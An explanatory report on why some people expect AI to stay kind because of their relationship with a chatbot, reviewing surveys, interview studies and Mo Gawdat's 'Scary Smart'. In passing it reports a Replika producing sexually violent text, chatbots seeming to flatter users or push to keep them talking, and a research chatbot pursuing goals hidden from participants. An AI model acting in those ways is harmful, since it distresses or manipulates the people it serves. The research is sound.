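# Lay beliefs that AI will stay benevolent because of a relationship with a chatbot

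## What the belief is and how people reason their way to it

Some people expect AI to stay kind, to them or to people in general, because of how they get on with their own chatbot. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes similar reasoning from a respondent to a survey Elon University ran in May 2026. The respondent calls ChatGPT "Bestie", considers it a friend, and has some fears about what AI will do and be capable of in the future. They conclude that it is best to "stay on its good side and be kind to it".

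This person likes a product that exists now, fears AI that does not exist yet, and hopes, but does not claim, that kindness today will help later. They are not typical. Elon's researchers surveyed companion users, meaning people who use a chatbot for emotional or social purposes. This definition is broad enough to include entertainment, and it covers 27% of American adults online. Even in this group, the written answers mostly described AI as a tool, and one respondent would drop their chatbot for a better one "with zero emotional response".

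Most of the evidence about this belief is indirect. Researchers have asked whether people trust a chatbot, call it a friend, believe it cares about them or say "please" to it. A person can do all of these things and still have no view, or a pessimistic one, about how AI will behave in ten years.

### Models, personas and memory

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again, so a reply grows by a word or part of a word at a time. During training, developers first adjust the billions of numbers inside the function until the model predicts a huge body of human writing well. Then they adjust the numbers further, rewarding replies that human raters or automatic graders score highly.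 Much of what users experience as helpfulness and good manners comes from this later stage. An ordinary conversation with the finished model does not change the numbers.

The persona is the character that the model presents in conversation. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that general-purpose models may lack a consistent personality across settings, but further training or written instructions can give them one. The same model can therefore be a brisk coding assistant for one customer and a devoted boyfriend for another. "Bestie" is one such persona, and the model underneath it replies to many other people at the same time.

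Memory in most chatbots is stored text. The app saves notes about the user, or passages from old chats, and feeds them to the model along with the new message. In early 2025, Kirk and colleagues wrote that most sessions started afresh, but the leading chatbots now routinely carry notes forward. Some users also keep their own. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions and found them writing "memory documents", records of the relationship that they could show the chatbot again if it stopped behaving as it usually did. If someone deletes the notes, the chatbot loses its record of the user, and the trained model is the same as before.

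Chats can also have a slower effect, through training. Newsday noted in a story on the Elon survey that AI companies often keep customers' conversations to train new versions of their products. A user's words may become a tiny part of a later model's training data, though the company chooses what to use and what to reward.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its users or developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Kirk and colleagues give a similar canonical definition: encoding values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. A persona may have been warm in every conversation a user has had with it, but to be reliable, the system must also behave as intended in situations that user has never seen, such as when it works alone for hours on a company's computers.

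### Lay theories

Most users don't think about any of this in terms of training and stored text. They rely on a lay theory (also called a "folk theory"), an informal explanation that non-experts use to predict how something will behave. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) describes such theories as often incomplete but still of some use for prediction. It gives the example of a refrigerator, whose dial people can use without understanding thermodynamics.

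The same researchers tested how well this works with social media feeds, not chatbots. They had 1,250 people look at a ranked feed of political posts and then guess which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. People did well even with very complex algorithms, provided that the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. When any of these conditions failed, their guesses were close to chance. So a simple lay theory can be right if its concept fits the system. "Friend" is one of the most familiar concepts people have, which may be part of its appeal, but its familiarity has no bearing on whether it fits a chatbot.

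*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) draws on focus groups to identify a few sources of people's theories about chatbots. People interpret terms such as "machine learning", draw conclusions from their own dealings with a chatbot, and compare it to familiar objects. Each of these could support a belief that AI will stay kind. The word "learning" can bring children to mind, months of pleasant chats can feel like a track record, and the nearest comparison for something that listens and answers is a person.

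### ELIZA and the media equation

People made that comparison even when chatbots were still primitive. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist using simple rules, many of which turned the user's statements into questions. Kirk and colleagues retell his best-known story about it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months and surely knew it was only a computer program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

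In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other, an idea they called the media equation. Nass and colleagues found that users preferred computers that matched their own personality, grew more like them over time, and flattered them. According to Kirk and colleagues' account of this research, a machine must do two things to trigger this social response. It must give social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and it must seem to be the source of what it says rather than a channel for somebody else. A phone doesn't seem to be the source of what it conveys, which is why people can spend five hours a day on one without coming to see it as a friend.

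None of this shows that anyone in 1966 or 1996 expected computers to be good. Wanting privacy with a program is a reaction in the moment, not a belief about how AI will treat people in the future. The older work does explain why users so readily feel rapport, a sense of mutual liking and understanding, with a chatbot. Memory strengthens that rapport. Kirk and colleagues list three marks of a close human relationship: each party's behaviour affects the other, neither is replaceable, and the past carries over into the present. A chatbot that adapts to one user can give the impression of all three. They add that whether the AI "feels" anything in return hardly matters for the effect on the user. That seems right for the user's wellbeing, but the AI's actual nature matters a good deal when predicting how it will act.

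### Five lines of reasoning

People who conclude from a relationship with a chatbot that AI will stay benevolent may reason from reciprocity, appeasement, familiarity, character or upbringing. These five categories are provisional and do not come from the researchers named here. People mix them freely, and most of the examples stop short of the full conclusion.

Reciprocity is the expectation that good treatment will be returned. A user who reasons this way thinks that because they are kind to the chatbot, it will be kind to them. In the longer list of written answers that the Imagining the Digital Future Center put online, one person is "very appreciative of Gemini" for its help. They ask whether it is doing well and has learned anything new, and they offer to answer its questions. This person is returning Gemini's help, but does not say they expect Gemini to do the same for them. Another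 respondent is kind because they suspect that machines have feelings "in some form", and asks only "why not just be nice?" They are acting out of decency and make no prediction about how machines will treat them.

Appeasement means being kind to AI as insurance in case it becomes powerful. Bestie's friend is the clearest example, and the idea has been a running joke since ChatGPT became public. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* cites a December 2022 post saying that anyone who leaves out "please" and "thank you" has clearly never seen a science fiction film. In April 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the cost of users' politeness "tens of millions of dollars well spent" and added "you never know", in a post that Dazed reproduced. About 12% of respondents in a December 2024 survey gave a possible robot uprising as their reason for being polite, according to TechRadar's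 *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, but some were presumably joking, so it is hard to tell how many people mean it.

Politeness alone is poor evidence of appeasement. Nathan Bos, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that he often says "please" because it makes his request clearer to the model, and "thank you" because of his well-mannered Michigan upbringing. The psychologist Sherry Turkle regards courtesy to a machine as a form of self-respect. Unlike the other four lines of reasoning, appeasement starts from fear. Someone who appeases AI need not believe it is good, only that it can be won over.

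Some people trust a chatbot out of familiarity, reasoning that it knows them and so is on their side. One Elon respondent wrote that AI "has learned me" and trusts it "because he's completely aware of who I am". It is easy to infer safety from being known, and among people the inference often holds, since those who know us best tend to be those who have stuck around. Other respondents describe the same knowledge without drawing that conclusion. One has let AI follow them across platforms and devices, and reports only that it gives good results. Another compares the relationship to a friendship, because telling AI more about oneself leads to better conversations and recommendations, but adds that AI has no concern for them and is merely good at giving that impression.

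The argument from character is that the chatbot has always been kind, so it is good. An Elon respondent calls AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me". Of these short answers, this one comes closest to an outright forecast, although the respondent doesn't give a reason for it. The argument doesn't depend on anything the user does, because a chatbot with a good character would be good to everybody.

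People can also keep making this argument after a chatbot behaves badly. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app sold as a companion. One woman's Replika had produced sexually violent text that gave her nightmares for days. She told the interviewers that when Replikas say hurtful things, she remembers that "this is not them" but comes from programming they do not control. By this reasoning, only kind replies are evidence of the companion's character, so no reply could count against it, even though the same model produces the kind and the cruel replies.

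### Upbringing, and Mo Gawdat's *Scary Smart*

The remaining line of reasoning is that AI learns to be good from how people treat it. Its best-known popular source is Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's lab for experimental projects. In September 2021, when his book *Scary Smart* was new, the law firm DLA Piper's podcast page *Raising responsible AI* (2021) summarized the book's message as a human responsibility to educate and parent AI.

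Gawdat traces the idea to a set of robot arms. He told the NZ Herald that the arms had been around for weeks when one picked up a yellow ball and held it up to the camera. The next day all the arms could do it, and two days after that they could pick up anything. "And then it hit me that they are children," he said, "very, very fast children" who were watching how people behave.

In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, an extract his publisher put online, Gawdat argues that preparing machines for an ethically complex world is like preparing a child for it. Parents cannot foresee every situation, so they teach the child to find answers. He believes that AI, being more intelligent than people, will find the righteous answer to many questions by itself, and that people should help it do so faster or at least not hinder it. He advises readers not to click on what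 recommendation engines push, to boycott AI that sells, spies, gambles or kills, and to use and praise AI that helps. He once clicked on a few videos of women exercising and his feed filled up with them, so he stopped. He writes that "the machine would change" if everyone did the same.

This claim is different from the slogan about children and better grounded. A feed does adjust to clicks, and developers do chase what customers want, but both respond to what people reward with attention and money, not to whether people are nice to a chatbot. The line about being good to the machines "in the hope that they'll be good to us too" comes from the publisher's introduction to the extract, which recasts Gawdat's idea about upbringing as one about reciprocity. Gawdat comes close to that idea only when he asks how machines would react, and what they would learn, if people considered machines' lives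 lesser.

Wogsland (2023), in a reader's review that shares the book's title, reduces the argument to a few claims, including that people will never control AI but can raise it to be a good child, and that ordinary people, not developers, are in charge of raising it. Wogsland loves the optimism but finds the analogy naive. A child with vastly more power than its parents could end up like the one in *Brightburn*, a 2019 horror film in which a boy with superhuman powers turns on the couple who raised him. The claim about who is in charge looks weaker still. Developers pick the training material and decide which replies to reward, so what ordinary users say to a chatbot may or may not affect its training.

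Milder versions of the idea are common. In TIME for Kids' *Should People Be Polite to AI?*, an 11-year-old reporter argues that people should be polite partly because AI systems learn from interacting with them. Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 people, 12 of whom believed their chats helped the chatbot learn and develop. That is a belief about data, though, and the researchers do not report that those 12 expected the chatbot to learn to be good.

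### Four objects of trust

People who say "I trust AI" may mean the chatbot on their phone, the company that runs it, AI in general, or future AI far more capable than today's. People often trust one of these and not another. Alex Suarez, a 74-year-old retired psychologist who spoke to Newsday, talks to chatbots about art, literature and her dreams, and has felt grateful to a machine. She also finds AI hard to trust because she thinks "a number of very nasty people" control it.

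The split between chatbot and company shows most clearly when a company changes its product. After OpenAI moved to retire its GPT-4o model, users campaigned under the name Keep4o to save it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts the campaign's posts by theme, with separate categories for people's experiences with the model and their trust in the company. Together they account for 17,335 posts, about 30% of those the researchers could classify. Of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed, 12 saw the platform as a mere conduit for their companion. When an update changed how the companion talked, they generally took it as something done to the companion from outside, and some users moved theirs to another company's model. "This chatbot" is therefore ambiguous, because these users mean the persona, which they can carry between models as a set of instructions and notes, while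 the model that determines what the persona says next can change.

Most of the people whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed had come away from their own chatbot with a more positive outlook on AI as a whole. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used a chatbot to interview thousands of its own users. Deep Ganguli, who leads its social impacts team, told Newsday that some of the heaviest users were also the most sceptical of AI, and that the same person may rely on Claude every working day and worry about what it will do to the economy. The two findings are compatible, because someone can feel positive about AI overall and still have a specific worry, but they do mean that a person's fondness for a chatbot is not a reliable guide to their opinion of AI.

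Future AI is the hardest of the four to have grounds for trusting, because nobody has interacted with it. Some of Elon's respondents distinguish it from present AI. One wrote that AI is "just a tool now" and asked, "who knows what the future will bring?" Another does not relate to present systems as sentient because they are not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across all kinds of tasks. Bestie's friend does not separate present AI from future AI. In their answer, "it" first refers to the ChatGPT they love talking to, and a few words later "its good side" refers to the AI whose future abilities they fear.

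## What surveys find about trust, care and politeness

Surveys find that people fairly commonly see a chatbot as a friend, feel that it cares, trust it and treat it politely, though the figures vary a good deal with the wording of the question and the people surveyed.

### The people in the Elon survey

The most detailed figures come from the survey that Bestie's friend answered. The polling firm YouGov ran it online for the Imagining the Digital Future Center from May 18 to 22, 2026, with help on the questions from Washington Post staff. YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet, then cut the sample to 4,031 to match the adult population in gender, age, race and education. It used screening questions about how often people used AI, and what for, to identify 1,000 companion users, and only they answered the full questionnaire.

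These 1,000 people are a quarter of the 4,031. The published figure of 27% is slightly higher, presumably because of weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembles the country. The margin of error for the companion users is about 3.7 percentage points either way, and wider for any smaller group among them.

Few "companion users" use chatbots for romance. Over the previous six months, 9% had used AI for romantic chat, compared with 72% for research, 66% for entertainment, 32% to discuss their feelings and 20% because of loneliness. Most had used ChatGPT (83%), while only 8% had used Character.AI, an app built around invented characters. Two-thirds of Americans who use a chatbot daily were companion users, compared with 30% of those who use one a few times a year. Companion users made up 38% of people aged 30 to 49 and 14% of those aged 65 and over.

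### Friendship, care and understanding

The share of companion users who see AI as a friend depends on the question. Early in the questionnaire, they chose between three descriptions of their relationship with AI. 45% chose "just a tool", like a search engine or a calculator, 38% chose mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. A little later, 42% agreed that they think of their interactions with AI as "a kind of friendship". Near the end, they were asked directly whether they consider AI to be a friend, and 31% said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated than that.

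The lowest of the three figures comes from a question with an easy middle option, and the highest from a statement to agree or disagree with, a format that tends to draw agreement. The Imagining the Digital Future Center put the 31% in its headline findings. That seems a fair choice, since the figure comes from the plainest question, but it covers only companion users. It works out to about 8% of all American adults online (0.27 × 0.31), which excludes anyone in the other 73% who might have given the same answer, because they weren't asked.

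Calling something a friend can be a loose way of talking. Elon also asked companion users what they think AI can do or feel:

| Statement about AI | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from its encounters with me | 75% | 14% | 9% |
| Has the capacity to think and reason | 60% | 16% | 22% |
| Understands me as a person | 43% | 22% | 32% |
| Makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 42% | 25% | 28% |
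| Cares about my well-being | 36% | 26% | 35% |

Companion users split almost evenly on whether AI cares about them. Far more think it learns from them, which is true in the limited sense that apps keep notes and companies may train on chats. Someone who agrees may only mean that a chatbot remembers their dog's name. The argument from upbringing depends on AI learning good values from good treatment, and the Elon survey had no question about that.

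The item on moral judgments comes nearest to the argument from character, but it is also ambiguous. A chatbot's refusal or warning can look like a moral judgment, so a user who resents the lecture could agree with the statement as readily as one who admires it. In the same survey, 16% said they often or sometimes feel judged after talking to AI. Even respondents who mean their agreement as a compliment may think AI has sound views on right and wrong without expecting it to act on them when nobody is watching.

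Some users influenced how caring their chatbot seems. Of the companion users, 28% had given a chatbot instructions on how to treat or respond to them, and 16% had set its personality traits. If a person asks for warmth and gets it, the warmth shows that the model follows instructions, but it is poor evidence of how the model would treat someone who had asked for something else.

People who use AI daily are nearly twice as likely as those who use it a few times a week or a few times a month to call it a friend (46% against 24%) and to agree that it cares about their well-being (53% against 29%). People whom Elon classed as low in sociability were also about twice as likely to call AI a friend as those it classed as high (44% against 23%). A single survey cannot show whether talking to AI every day makes it seem caring or people who find it caring talk to it more.

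Daily AI users are more hopeful than less frequent users about AI's benefits, but the two groups barely differ on its harms. Elon asked about eleven ways in which AI might change society. Among daily users, 67% expect greater economic productivity, compared with 46% of people who use AI weekly or monthly. In both groups, 57% expect more isolation and loneliness, and 55% of daily users expect that people will find it harder to get a job or meaningful work, compared with 54% of the others. These results give no sign that people who spend a lot of time with chatbots stop worrying. They are only a rough test of whether closeness to a chatbot makes people expect good things from AI in general, because they sort people by how often they use AI and not by whether they call it a friend, and none of the predictions is about how AI itself will treat people.

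Companion users also have reservations about the chatbots. Forty-seven percent trust the information and advice they get from AI completely or quite a lot, and 31% have that much trust that their conversations are private. Thirty-five percent say that AI seems to agree with them too much, and 27% say that it seems to want to keep them talking. These answers suggest that many people enjoy the company without being fooled by it.

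### Warmer metaphors for AI

Elon's figures come from one week in May 2026, but an older study by Cheng and colleagues, from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, looked at change over time. Lazzaro (2025) described it for Fortune in *People increasingly view chatbots as if they were friends*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers gradually recruited a nationally representative sample of nearly 13,000 Americans and asked them for a metaphor to describe AI. The idea is that a metaphor can reveal an impression that people might not state if asked directly. For instance, people who called the early internet a "superhighway" thought of it as a way of getting to places.

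Comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer over those months. Human-like metaphors, such as "friend", "teacher", "assistant" and "god", became 34% more frequent. The warmth implied by the metaphors rose by 41%, while the implied competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a 34% rise would take human-like metaphors from, say, 30 in every hundred answers to about 40.

Psychologists use "warmth" to mean how friendly and well-meaning someone seems, and "competence" to mean how able they seem to act on their intentions. Warmth is therefore the closest measure of perceived benevolence in these surveys, but it only captures how people saw the AI they knew in 2023 and 2024. The metaphors listed also don't all imply benevolence, since an assistant is human-like but need not be fond of anyone, and a god can be warm or cruel.

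The fall in perceived competence matters here because people who expect a powerful AI to stay kind must see it as both warm and capable. They have little reason to wonder whether a friendly but incompetent AI will stay benevolent. Perceived competence may have risen since then. In May 2026, 54% of Elon's companion users said that AI is smarter than they are, including 32% who said it is a lot smarter. However, the two studies asked different people different questions, so comparing them doesn't establish a trend.

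The studies also differ on age. Lazzaro reports that older participants trusted AI more than younger ones, and that non-white participants, particularly Black participants, trusted it more than white participants. In the Elon survey, by contrast, half of companion users under 45 trust AI's information and advice completely or quite a lot, compared with 38% of those 45 and over. The results may differ because Elon surveyed only companion users, or because trust in AI is not the same as trust in a chatbot's advice.

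### Trust in chatbots and in the companies behind them

Outside the United States, the most quoted figures come from *Global Dialogues*, a series of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that wants the public to have more say in AI. Each round has about 1,000 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform where they write answers and respond to each other's. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and describes the sample as representative of the globe.

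That description is generous. A thousand people spread over 70 countries comes to about 15 per country, all of them online and paid to answer questions. On one question about AI's effect on personal relationships, agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America, but some of that gap is probably noise because the regional samples are small. The worldwide totals are less noisy, though they only describe internet users who sign up for studies.

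Published figures for how many people trust their chatbot to act in their best interests range from 50% to 58%, and most of the confusion comes from mixing up survey rounds. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports 58% for the fourth round, held in May 2025 with 1,052 participants in 68 countries, compared with 28% for elected officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports 50%, which combines the third (March 2025, 986 people), fourth and sixth (August 2025, 1,032 people) rounds. A footnote explains this, but the article opens with a sample of 1,058 people, the size of the fourth round, so readers could easily attribute the 50% to that round alone.

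If the project asked the same question each time, the share who said yes must have been much lower in the other two rounds than in the fourth. Half of the 3,076 people in the three rounds is 1,538. Subtracting the roughly 614 who said yes in the fourth round leaves 924 of the other 2,018, or about 46%. The 12-point gap is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The fourth round was about relationships between people and AI, and spending half an hour on that subject may have made participants more trusting, but this is a guess. The index puts trust in AI chatbots at 55% for the year as a whole. The reported figures all fall between half and three-fifths.

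The index also reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This resembles the fourth-round result but means something different. If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, the share who trust chatbots but not officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The index may rest on a separate calculation, but if it only rewords the earlier result, it presents the upper limit of that range as the finding.

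Trust in the companies is much lower, at 35% in the fourth round, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for people to control their own data. Some of the 23-point gap may come from the wording of the questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that participants said how far they trust chatbots "to act in their best interests" and how far they trust AI companies "to do what is right". A company could fail the second test by polluting a river while still giving its customers good service. However, the same gap appeared in three separate rounds, and trust in chatbots is also high compared with trust in other groups on the best-interests question. Chatbots scored about 12 points higher than faith and community leaders on that question, and only family doctors and public research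 institutions scored higher than chatbots.

In the fourth round, according to Project Liberty, most participants did not believe that AI genuinely cares about them, even though 70.5% used it for emotional support. Many people evidently trust a chatbot to serve their interests without believing that it cares what happens to them, perhaps as they would trust a good reference book or a competent pharmacist. This counts against reading the 58% as a measure of perceived benevolence. It is also another reason not to treat that figure as a forecast, since the question was about the chatbot that people already use.

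However, 36.3% of participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's index had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, published some of their reasons and the number of other participants who agreed with each. One person (with 45 in agreement) mentioned an AI that gave "the feedback I expected". Another (39) mentioned the moments "when he says he understands human feelings". A third (34) wrote that "she" had understood exactly what they meant and had suggested ways to resolve a situation. These are reasons for thinking that a chatbot is responsive. The second relies on the chatbot's statement about itself, which a model can produce whether or not it is true.

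### Politeness and the robot uprising

Politeness is less closely related to the belief than trust, which at least concerns what a chatbot will do for its user. But questions about politeness are the closest pollsters have come to asking whether people try to appease AI. In December 2024 Future, the publisher that owns TechRadar, surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom. Of the Americans, 51% used AI. TechRadar reported that 67% of these users said they were always polite to it, and that 18% of the polite users gave a possible AI uprising as their reason.

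The share of American AI users who are polite with an uprising in mind is therefore 0.67 × 0.18, or about 12%. The British figures of 71% and 17% give the same result. TechRadar called this 12% of respondents, but only about half of the respondents used AI, so it is closer to 6% of everybody Future surveyed. The 18% and the 12% describe the same people, first as a share of polite users and then as a share of all users, so the difference is not a fall over time. Politeness rose by 3% in the United States and 11% in the United Kingdom in the three months after Future's previous survey.

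Of the 510 Americans surveyed, about 260 used AI and about 175 of those were always polite, so 18% of the polite users is only 31 people. In both countries, the two reasons TechRadar lists, being nice and fearing an uprising, add up to 100% of polite users. Apparently people could choose only between these two. Someone who says "please" out of habit, or to get better answers, would have had to pick one of them, and might have picked the uprising because it is funnier. TechRadar's senior AI writer, John-Anthony Disotto, thinks many people are "subconsciously scared of what the future holds", but the survey provides no evidence either way.

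Other polls, which gave people more reasons to choose from, found motives for politeness that don't require a view about AI's future behaviour. In June 2024 Talker Research, a company that runs surveys for news stories, asked 2,000 Americans how they speak to AI, voice assistants and automated services. Among the polite ones, the most common explanation was "it's just my way" (68%), and 29% said that everyone deserves manners, whether human or not. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, from July 2025, found practical motives among British adults. It reported that 36% thought politeness makes a helpful answer more likely, and around three in ten thought it improves accuracy or detail. An office worker in a poll covered by the Miami Herald's *Why majority of office workers say 'please' to AI* was concerned about their own habits, saying "I don't want to train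 myself to be rude even to a robot".

The Ipsos survey also suggests that people can be polite to AI without being hopeful about it. Two-thirds of British users said they always or sometimes use polite language with AI. In the same sample of 2,189 adults, 64% disagreed that AI can feel emotion, 56% agreed that its advance threatens the current structure of society, and only 29% said it has a positive effect on society. Ipsos did not publish these answers for polite users alone, but the majorities are large enough that many people probably say "please" to something they think has no feelings and may do harm.

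On April 30, 2025, YouGov asked 3,516 American adults a single question, *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025). The three answers drew 46%, 26% and 28%, so at most 46% said that people should be polite. In Talker's poll a year earlier, 48% said that AI deserves politeness, and 27% said that it is fine to be rude or shout at it because it has no feelings.

### How wording and samples move the figures

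Polls on politeness to AI differ mostly because they ask different questions of different people, though headlines often give the impression that people are becoming nicer or ruder to it. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, conducted in the summer of 2025. The United Arab Emirates was the most polite country at 55.5%, followed by Mexico at 54.1% and India at 50.2% (Khaleej Times, *'Please, ChatGPT'*, 2025). Americans came near the bottom, half a year after two-thirds of American users had told Future that they were always polite. In February 2026, IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* reported a poll for the greeting card company Moonpig in which fewer than a quarter of British adults thanked AI tools. Moore's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when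 speaking to AI* followed in November 2026, and its headline adds that some people even apologize.

| Source | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar, December 2024 | US AI users | Always polite to AI | 67% |
| TechRadar, December 2024 | UK AI users | Always polite to AI | 71% |
| KTVZ, June–July 2025 | AI users in 17 countries | Regularly say "please" or "thank you" | 43% |
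| Ipsos, July 2025 | British AI users | Always or sometimes use polite language | 67% |
| Miami Herald | US office workers who use AI | Say "please" and "thank you" | 86% |
| Miami Herald | US office workers who use AI | Do so every single time | 27% |
| IT Brief UK, February 2026 | UK adults | Thank AI tools for answering | 23% |
| Moore, November 2026 | Britons | Say "please" or "thank you" | 70% |

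The two rows for office workers come from the same people in the same poll, and adding "every single time" lowers the figure from 86% to 27%. Moonpig's number is low because its sample was adults in general, including those who never use AI, and its question covered only thanks. The British rows are therefore not evidence that politeness fell sharply and then recovered.

In Moonpig's poll, slightly more people thanked their in-car navigation (27%) than thanked ChatGPT or Gemini. Hardly anyone can be hoping that a satnav will remember being thanked. People often thank machines by reflex, so a poll that counts thank-yous will include many reflexive ones along with any that express fear or affection.

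Reported rudeness is just as sensitive to wording. In Talker's 2024 poll, 7% described themselves as sometimes impolite to AI. According to the headline of *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026), a third of American chatbot users swear at or insult their chatbots. People may have become ruder between the two surveys, but Talker's respondents were choosing the description that suited them best, so someone who was usually civil but swore once would count only in the later figure. The one-third figure is also some evidence against the idea that users in general are polite because they fear being remembered.

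Nearly all of these samples are opt-in, meaning that people volunteered for a panel or clicked on an offer rather than being chosen at random from the population. Pollsters can partly correct for this. YouGov matched and weighted Elon's respondents to official population figures and to the 2024 presidential vote, and Ipsos also weighted its sample. Talker set quotas but did not weight its data, and it paid people in points worth a small amount of money. It removed bots, duplicates and anyone who finished in less than a third of the typical time. These checks catch careless answers but not joking ones, and they don't correct for the likelihood that people who take online surveys for points are more at ease with chatbots than other people are.

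### The nearest thing to a direct question

The survey question closest to this belief comes from a 2024 Talker Research poll, in which 39% of 2,000 respondents thought that the way people have treated AI and voice assistants will "be taken into account somehow" in the future. This is more than three times the share of AI users in Future's survey who said they were polite because of a possible uprising. The two results are compatible, because a person can think their behaviour will count and still say "thank you" for another reason.

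The item does not specify who will take this into account. It could be a future AI that remembers its friends, a company that scores its customers, or an employer who reads the logs. The word "somehow" also makes it easy to agree for anyone with a vague feeling that everything online gets stored. Someone who expects an AI to reward polite users and punish rude ones believes in a strict AI rather than a benevolent one, and has more in common with people who try to appease AI than with people who trust it.

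The poll is also two and a half years old, and Future's is two. In 2024 most chats still started with no memory of earlier ones, so the 39% figure mostly reflects views about imagined machines. People who now use chatbots that keep notes on them might answer differently, though it is hard to say in which direction.

None of these surveys asked people directly whether AI will stay benevolent because of how they, or people in general, treat it. To ask this, pollsters would have to specify which AI they mean, since a person may trust their own chatbot and fear its successors. They would also need to separate "AI will treat me well" from "AI will treat people well", and to ask why respondents treat AI as they do, with habit, better answers and "I'm joking" among the options. Written answers to the Elon survey show that a few people volunteer something like this reasoning, but it is unknown how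 many others would agree with it if asked.

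## What users say in interviews and online communities

Interviews and online posts include people's reasons, which the polls mostly leave out, but they can't show how common those reasons are. Researchers recruit interviewees from volunteers and heavy users, and a forum contains only the people who choose to post there, so very few people may hold an argument that appears often. None of these researchers set out to ask whether AI will stay benevolent, so the evidence is what people say about loyalty, duty and blame while discussing other topics.

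### Ordinary users and a chatbot called Day

Li and colleagues ran focus groups in which laypeople shared their theories about how generative chatbots work, including where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what characteristics it has and what they could expect from it. These theories also shaped their strategies for dealing with chatbots, which can make a mistaken theory hard to give up. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot returns good treatment will be nice to it and get a pleasant reply, but a model trained to be helpful would probably have been pleasant anyway.

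For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. The conversations totaled about 75 hours. The researchers gave Day a goal for each conversation without telling the participants, so it sometimes pressed for more detail and sometimes changed the subject. In interviews afterward, participants reread their own chats, then read excerpts from other people's, and finally saw Day's goals and the notes it had kept on them.

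*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the participants (11 of 22) described the chatbot Day as having its own agenda. There was an agenda, but it belonged to the researchers. Learning this changed how all 22 participants saw their conversations, yet they kept using phrases such as "Day wanted depth".

Seeing a mind in Day did not always make people trust it. Some felt pushed when it kept asking about their feelings, and some were uneasy when it "remembered too much", the opposite of what the argument from familiarity predicts. Participants also looked for reciprocity from Day and felt guilty after trolling it. In a related study by the same team, Day inferred people's values from their chats, and 13 of 20 participants came away convinced that AI can understand human values. But participants distinguished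 sharply between understanding values and having them. The argument from character requires an AI to have good values, and understanding people's values doesn't show that it does.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 people from a survey of 202 heavy users, half of whom used ChatGPT and half Replika. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers found them through Prolific, Facebook, Reddit and Discord.

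In the survey, Replika users reported more love, gratitude, respect and emotional trust toward their chatbot than ChatGPT users did. They were also more positive about AI in general, but the two groups found AI similarly threatening. The groups differed in other ways, including how much they knew about AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of affection. The results are still consistent with the idea that people can love a chatbot without becoming less afraid of AI.

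In interviews, some Replika users said they felt moral duties to their companion, whether or not they thought it had real feelings. One was the woman who had blamed her Replika's violent text on its programming. She is 40 and has a disability that makes it hard to leave home. "What are my ethical obligations as a partner in the relationship?" she asked. One duty she named was saving a copy of their chats at least once a month, because she has a body and can do things in the world that Replika can't. She also thought Replika would probably never reject her. A person might leave because that was best for their own life, but she apparently didn't expect this of Replika. Her prediction of loyalty seems to rest more on the chatbot's lack of competing interests than on its goodness.

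She describes duties that a user owes a chatbot. Reciprocity would support a forecast that AI will stay benevolent only if the chatbot owed the user something in return, and none of the quoted interviewees claims that it does. More Replika users (8 of 15) than ChatGPT users (4 of 15) believed that chats help a chatbot learn and develop, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

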